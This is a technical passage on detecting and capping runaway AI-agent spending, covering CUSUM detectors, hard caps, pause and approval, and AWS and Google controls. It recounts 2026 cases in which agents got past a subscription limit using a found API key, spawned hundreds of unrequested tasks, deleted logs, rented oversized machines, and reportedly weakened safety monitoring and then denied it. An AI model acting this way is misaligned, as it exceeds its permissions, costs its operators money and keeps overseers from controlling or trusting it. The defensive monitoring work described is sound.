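The study monitored errors, but an agent can also overspend by making calls too fast. The accounting agent made more than four calls a second, and each may have cost no more than usual. If so, a CUSUM of cost per call would have missed the problem. An operator can avoid this by also monitoring total cost per minute.

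### The missing experiment

A direct test would use the spending logs of real agents that repeat similar tasks. Researchers would estimate a baseline from one period of healthy runs, set the detectors' thresholds on a second, and inject faults into a third. Li took a similar approach to test drift in AI judges, both with and without a change in the data.

The detectors should include a Shewhart chart, an EWMA, one or more CUSUMs, an e-detector and a simple fixed limit, all with the same mean time to false alarm. Researchers should set thresholds on runs in their original order, since shuffling would remove the clusters of high-usage runs that cause many false alarms.

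Checking the false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. An estimate based on n false alarms has a relative standard error of about 1/√n, so measuring a mean of 741 runs between false alarms to within 10% takes about 100 false alarms, or 74,000 healthy runs. The company with 1,000 invoice agents would produce that many in about a week. Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs, enough for only about 16 false alarms. Their data also include at most 16 runs for any one combination of task, model and agent software. Researchers with that many runs in total could instead aim for one false alarm every 100 runs.

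The simplest injected fault multiplies the cost of every run after a random change point, which preserves the real variation between runs. Gradual faults would multiply costs by a factor that grows with each run. For the invoice agent, the theory in the earlier sections predicts roughly these amounts of excess spend before an alarm:

| Injected fault | Shewhart chart | CUSUM with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
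| Lasting rise of 10% | $28 | $8 |
| Lasting rise of 30% | $18 | $4 |
| Doubling | $4 | $3 |
| Sixfold surge | $5 | $6 |
| Growth of 1% a run | $12 | $4 |

These predictions assume independent, normally distributed log costs. If expensive failures and clusters in real logs require a much higher CUSUM threshold, its advantage could shrink or disappear. The 30% rise is the best test because the predicted difference is large. About 100 injected faults would be enough to confirm that difference, but distinguishing CUSUM from EWMA would take many more.

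Excess spend is a better measure than detection delay because it includes losses from faults that a detector misses. For example, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tests a CUSUM that looks for the point where a model's text starts to contain invented claims. At equal false-alarm rates, the CUSUM takes 11 to 13 tokens to detect this point and a simpler method takes 31, but the CUSUM's figure covers only the cases it catches. In a spending test, the missed faults could be the most expensive, so the test should count their losses until the log ends or a hard cap stops the agent.

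A second stage should test live agents under a strict spending limit, because multiplying recorded costs can't reproduce every effect of a real fault. Researchers could switch off the cache, break a tool or remove a loop's stopping condition. The flaws that Hou and colleagues found in published code would provide realistic loops. Researchers should also include legitimate changes, such as longer invoices or a new model, and count the resulting alarms separately. For deliberate attacks, they could report the largest excess per run that an adversary can sustain without triggering an alarm.

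## Alarms, hard caps and stopping the agent

A hard cap stops an agent at a fixed limit. The limit can be a number of dollars, tokens, calls or sub-agents, and it can apply to a single run, a day's work or a whole account.

### What a cap guarantees

A cap limits the total loss even when the cause is a fault nobody anticipated. An agent that can spend at most $30 a day can waste at most $30 a day. This guarantee holds from the first run because it needs no baseline, although choosing a sensible cap requires some idea of what the work costs. A change-point detector can guarantee only an average delay between the start of a fault and the alarm, and that average depends on assumptions about the data.

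The safest way to enforce a hard cap is to check it before every paid call. The software that forwards calls to the provider calculates the most the next call could cost from the input length and the maximum output length. It adds this to the money already spent and the money reserved for calls in progress, and refuses the call if the total would exceed the cap. When a call ends, the software releases any reserved money the call did not use. If it counted only finished calls, 100 sub-agents each waiting for a 50-cent call could push the bill $50 over the cap.

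Some limits do not work as caps. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes an example from July 2026. One of the developer's ten sessions of the coding agent Codex used up its subscription allowance, then wrote programs that called OpenAI's paid service directly, using a key from a configuration file in the working folder, and spent about $453 in a day. The allowance limited only work billed to the subscription. The account also had a $600 monthly spending limit, but the bill for July came to $812.47. The developer concluded that the spending limit had acted as a notification and advises others not to rely on such limits to stop a sudden burst of spending.

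Even a hard cap does not detect waste below it. It also stops good runs that use a lot of resources, along with bad ones. Nearly all the runs that hit Smékal's first limit on model calls finished successfully under a higher one.

### A cap and a detector together

Suppose the invoice agent, which completes 10 runs a day, has a cap of $5 a run and another of $30 a day. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 9.2 receives one figure per finished run, and its alarm stops the agent. A healthy agent would almost never reach either cap. If nobody looks at the agent for 30 days, the average excess spend is roughly:

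| Fault | No controls | Caps only | Detector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run costs 30% more | $94 | $94 | $7 | $7 |
| Every run costs twice as much | $313 | $313 | $6 | $6 |
| Every run loops until something stops it, at $10 a minute | $432,000 | $710 | $432,000 | $8 |

The caps have no effect on the first two faults. In the third row, the detector alone can't catch the fault because the first loop never ends, so CUSUM never receives a figure for that run. The $5 cap ends the run, which gives CUSUM the figure, and the second capped run triggers the alarm. With the caps alone, the agent would start again every morning and waste about $24 a day.

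The caps guarantee that the agent spends no more than $900 in the 30 days, and the detector makes the loss from ordinary faults much smaller than that. An operator who has a detector can also set the caps higher, so they rarely interrupt legitimate work.

### Three cases from 2026

#### A Codex agent's 826 child tasks

On July 10, 2026, a user asked Codex to check part of a program's user interface. According to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), the agent created 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model, and moved on to the program's backend, security audits and release. The estimated cost was $78,000. The user had no spending cap and received no alert.

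Cross's article appears to be the only detailed account, and the $78,000 estimate is rough. The user's local counters recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 child tasks. Even if that group accounted for the whole $78,000, the price would be only 53 cents per million tokens. Perhaps most of the tokens were cheap cache reads, the counters included some tokens more than once, or the true cost was higher.

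The average child task cost about $94. If large coding tasks on that account normally cost about as much, a monitor of cost per task would not have raised an alarm. The operator needed a monitor that attributed every child task to the original prompt. Suppose the user's prompts normally led to fewer than five child tasks and the monitor raised an alarm at the twentieth. At the average cost, the agent would have spent about $1,900 by then if the tasks ran one after another, and much less if they started together. A monitor of total spending per minute should also have caught the jump, but Cross doesn't give the timing of the tasks, so we can't tell how soon.

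A cap would have done better if the child tasks had shared it. A $500 budget for the whole prompt would have stopped the work at 0.6% of the estimated cost, without needing any spending history. A separate $100 cap on each child task would have allowed $82,600 in total, more than the agent's estimated spending.

#### Oversized machines on DN42

DN42 is a hobby network on which people practise running internet infrastructure. In May 2026 an agent with full access to its operator's AWS account set out to index the network. In its first message to the network's members, the agent mentioned a deadline the following week, when the operator's AWS key would expire (Lan Tian, 2026, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*).

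According to InfoQ, the agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each for a job that community members thought a $5-a-month server could do. It then duplicated the machines by repeatedly applying the same setup template. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and faced a bill of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, most of the bill came from the duplicates, which the agent created when it retried failed deployments. That article misidentifies Lan Tian as the agent's operator, so Cross's account of the Codex case also warrants some caution.

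The job had no spending history, so a CUSUM would have had no baseline. A detector using billing data would have raised an alarm about a day later, around the time the operator saw the charge. The best monitor would have been a fixed rule applied to AWS's log of actions, such as an alert whenever an agent rents a machine with more than four processors. It would have raised an alarm within minutes of the first rental. At the average rate of $272 an hour, ten minutes of use would have cost about $45.

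A dollar cap that relied on the same late billing data would not have helped. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends capping machine size instead, by blocking the expensive types. AWS would then have refused the agent's first request, before it cost anything. The agent might still have rented many small machines, so the operator would need to limit their number as well.

#### Wallets that refill themselves

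Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, checked his usage dashboard and found that his coding agent had cost him $1,000 in one weekend. He paid for the agent from a token wallet that charged his card $1,000 whenever it ran out. Many of his employees must ask for approval when they reach a spending limit, but he had set no limit for himself.

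Counting refills would have been too coarse, because each refill shows only that the previous $1,000 has been spent. Jenkins needed a monitor that compared hourly spending with a baseline from his earlier sessions. It could have raised an alarm during the weekend, though Lichtenberg doesn't give the hourly figures needed to say when.

Smaller refills provide better data. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes returning from two weeks in Europe to find that a looping Codex agent had triggered $5 refills, sometimes more than 20 in a day, for a total of just under $500. If the agent normally needed one refill a week and refills were independent, three in one day would happen by chance about once every six years. An alarm set for the third refill in a day would have sounded after about $15.

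A monthly limit on refills would have been simpler in both cases, and Albergotti recommends one. For Jenkins, a request for approval after the first $200 might have worked better than stopping the agent. He thought only some of the money had been wasted, and nobody else could judge how much.

### Graded responses

An alarm can send a notification, slow the agent down, pause it for approval or end the run. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends slowing agents down and asking for approval instead of shutting them off, so that they can keep completing tasks at a lower rate.

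A mild response does less harm when the alarm is false, so an operator can use it on weaker evidence. Suppose that a needless notification costs $1 of someone's time, a needless pause costs $10 and a needless termination costs $50. If a 30% rise affects the invoice agent about once in 1,000 runs, the earlier formula for choosing the CUSUM threshold gives:

| Response | Threshold h | Mean time to false alarm, in runs | Mean delay, in runs | Excess spend by then |
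|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify someone | 5.3 | 1,300 | 13 | $4 |
| Pause for approval | 7.6 | 12,600 | 19 | $6 |
| Terminate | 9.2 | 63,000 | 23 | $7 |

The formula assumes that each response ends the waste, so the first row is right only if someone reads the message and acts on it. If nobody does, the pause follows about six runs later, and the delay costs an extra $2. These stages would be far too slow for an agent that wastes $800 a minute, so the first alarm should pause it.

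Slowing an agent down helps with bursts. A limit of six calls a minute would have cut the accounting agent's losses to about $20 a minute, so if a person had taken ten minutes to respond, the loss would have been about $200. Slowing down the invoice agent after a 30% rise would only give the engineer more time, because each invoice would still cost 30% too much.

A slowdown can also hide the fault that caused it. Once the agent is limited to six calls a minute, a monitor of calls per minute will not detect anything unusual. If the limit lifts automatically when the call rate returns to normal, the agent will speed up, trigger another alarm and be slowed again. The limit should therefore stay in place until someone removes it.

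#### The cost of a wrong stop

The cost of a wrong stop depends mostly on how much work the agent loses. In the earlier example, the run's history grows by 1,000 tokens a step. If the operator terminates the run at step 40 and restarts it, the agent must send 820,000 input tokens to return to the same point. If the operator pauses the run and saves its history, the agent sends 40,000 tokens when it resumes. The cache will probably have expired by then, so those tokens would be billed at full price, which is 16 cents on Claude Opus 5.5.

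Software outside the agent should save the history, since having the model summarise its work uses tokens and may fail if the model is stuck in a loop. The software should also save a list of the actions the agent has completed. If a pause falls between paying a supplier and recording the payment, an agent that resumes without this list may pay twice. The software can reduce this risk by letting the current action finish and pausing before the next one, unless the current action is the problem.

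A pause must also apply to the agent's child tasks, or they will keep using resources while the parent waits. Rented machines are harder to handle because they cost money while the agent is idle, but deleting them may destroy the results. An operator can decide in advance which machines the software may switch off and which need a person's approval.

A request for approval should show how much the agent has spent, how much is normal for the task, and what the agent has produced so far. In the forum discussion of the $453 Codex bill, another participant proposed that approval should authorise a limited sum for the task, so that it doesn't become one more prompt people click through. For the invoice agent, approval might add $5 to the cap for one run. If nobody replies, the agent should remain paused.

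### What AWS and Google offer

AWS describes five levels of maturity in controlling agents' costs. At the lowest, a company discovers overspending from its monthly bill. At the third, it has separate budgets for each cycle of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day, and its software cuts the agent off when a budget runs out. It also has detectors for reasoning loops and bursts of tool calls, which AWS says a company should detect within minutes. AWS also warns against restricting agents so heavily that they fail to complete their tasks.

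At the fifth level, the detectors update their thresholds automatically from rolling baselines. A company that does this should also keep a fixed baseline to catch slow rises in resource use.

AWS's older account-wide budget alerts still depend on billing data that arrives late. InfoQ describes a small agency that normally spent $10 to $15 a month on AWS and lost $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to call Claude models. Any reasonable detector would have flagged a jump of that size if the data had arrived in time.

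In July 2026, Google announced a public preview of spending caps for AI services. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). When spending reaches the cap, Google blocks further paid use of that service within minutes but deletes nothing. The block remains until someone lifts it with one click. The customer still pays for any capacity it has already committed to buy.

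A delay of a few minutes is short enough for most faults, but the accounting agent would have spent about another $4,000 in five minutes. The monthly period is a bigger limitation. The company with 1,000 invoice agents spends about $313,000 in a healthy 30-day month, so it might set its cap at $375,000. A runaway agent that starts on the first day could spend the whole month's budget before the cap stops it. The company would need to set its own smaller daily caps.

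Google also emails administrators when spending reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget. In a normal month, the company would receive the 50% email on about day 18. Receiving it on day 2 would be strong evidence of a fault.

A cap on a whole service can also stop healthy agents that share the project with a runaway one. InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own AWS account, which lets operators block one without affecting the others. Separate Google projects would have the same advantage.

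### Keeping the meter and the stop outside the agent's control

An agent's own log can miss spending even if the agent does nothing to hide it. When the developer's Codex session called the paid service through programs it had written, Codex's request log recorded none of the 1,917 calls because the programs had made them. The developer found the calls on the billing dashboard. For the 826 child tasks, Cross reports that the agent deleted most of its logs. About 2,550 older threads survived on the user's machine, but only as metadata that did not show what the agent had done. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it.

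Missing records are especially dangerous for a chart with only an upper limit. If the monitor counts a missing figure as zero, the CUSUM falls, and an agent that has deleted its log appears to use unusually few resources. The monitor should treat missing data as a fault. It can also compare the agent's count of calls with the provider's. If someone had set up this comparison, a difference of 1,917 calls would have exposed the Codex session on the first day.

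The most reliable place for the meter is between the agent and whatever it pays for. The agent sends its calls through a gateway that holds the real keys, records costs and enforces the cap. The agent has only a temporary credential for the gateway, so calls from any programs it writes are counted too. This arrangement fails if the agent can find another key, as the Codex session did. The developer now advises keeping live keys out of an agent's working folder and using a separate key for each service, so that charges can be traced to their source.

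The agent must not control the stop either. Members of the DN42 network tried to divert the agent with misleading answers and software designed to waste its tokens, but Cross reports that it kept running. Only the operator could shut it down. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stop at $5 is a useful precaution but not a cap, because the agent may misread or ignore it.

Ending the agent's main process may leave its programs running and its rented machines switched on. To stop the spending, the operator must revoke the agent's credentials and shut down everything it started, using a list kept by the gateway or the cloud provider. An operator can rehearse this by running a harmless loop on a small budget and measuring the time from the alarm to the last charge.
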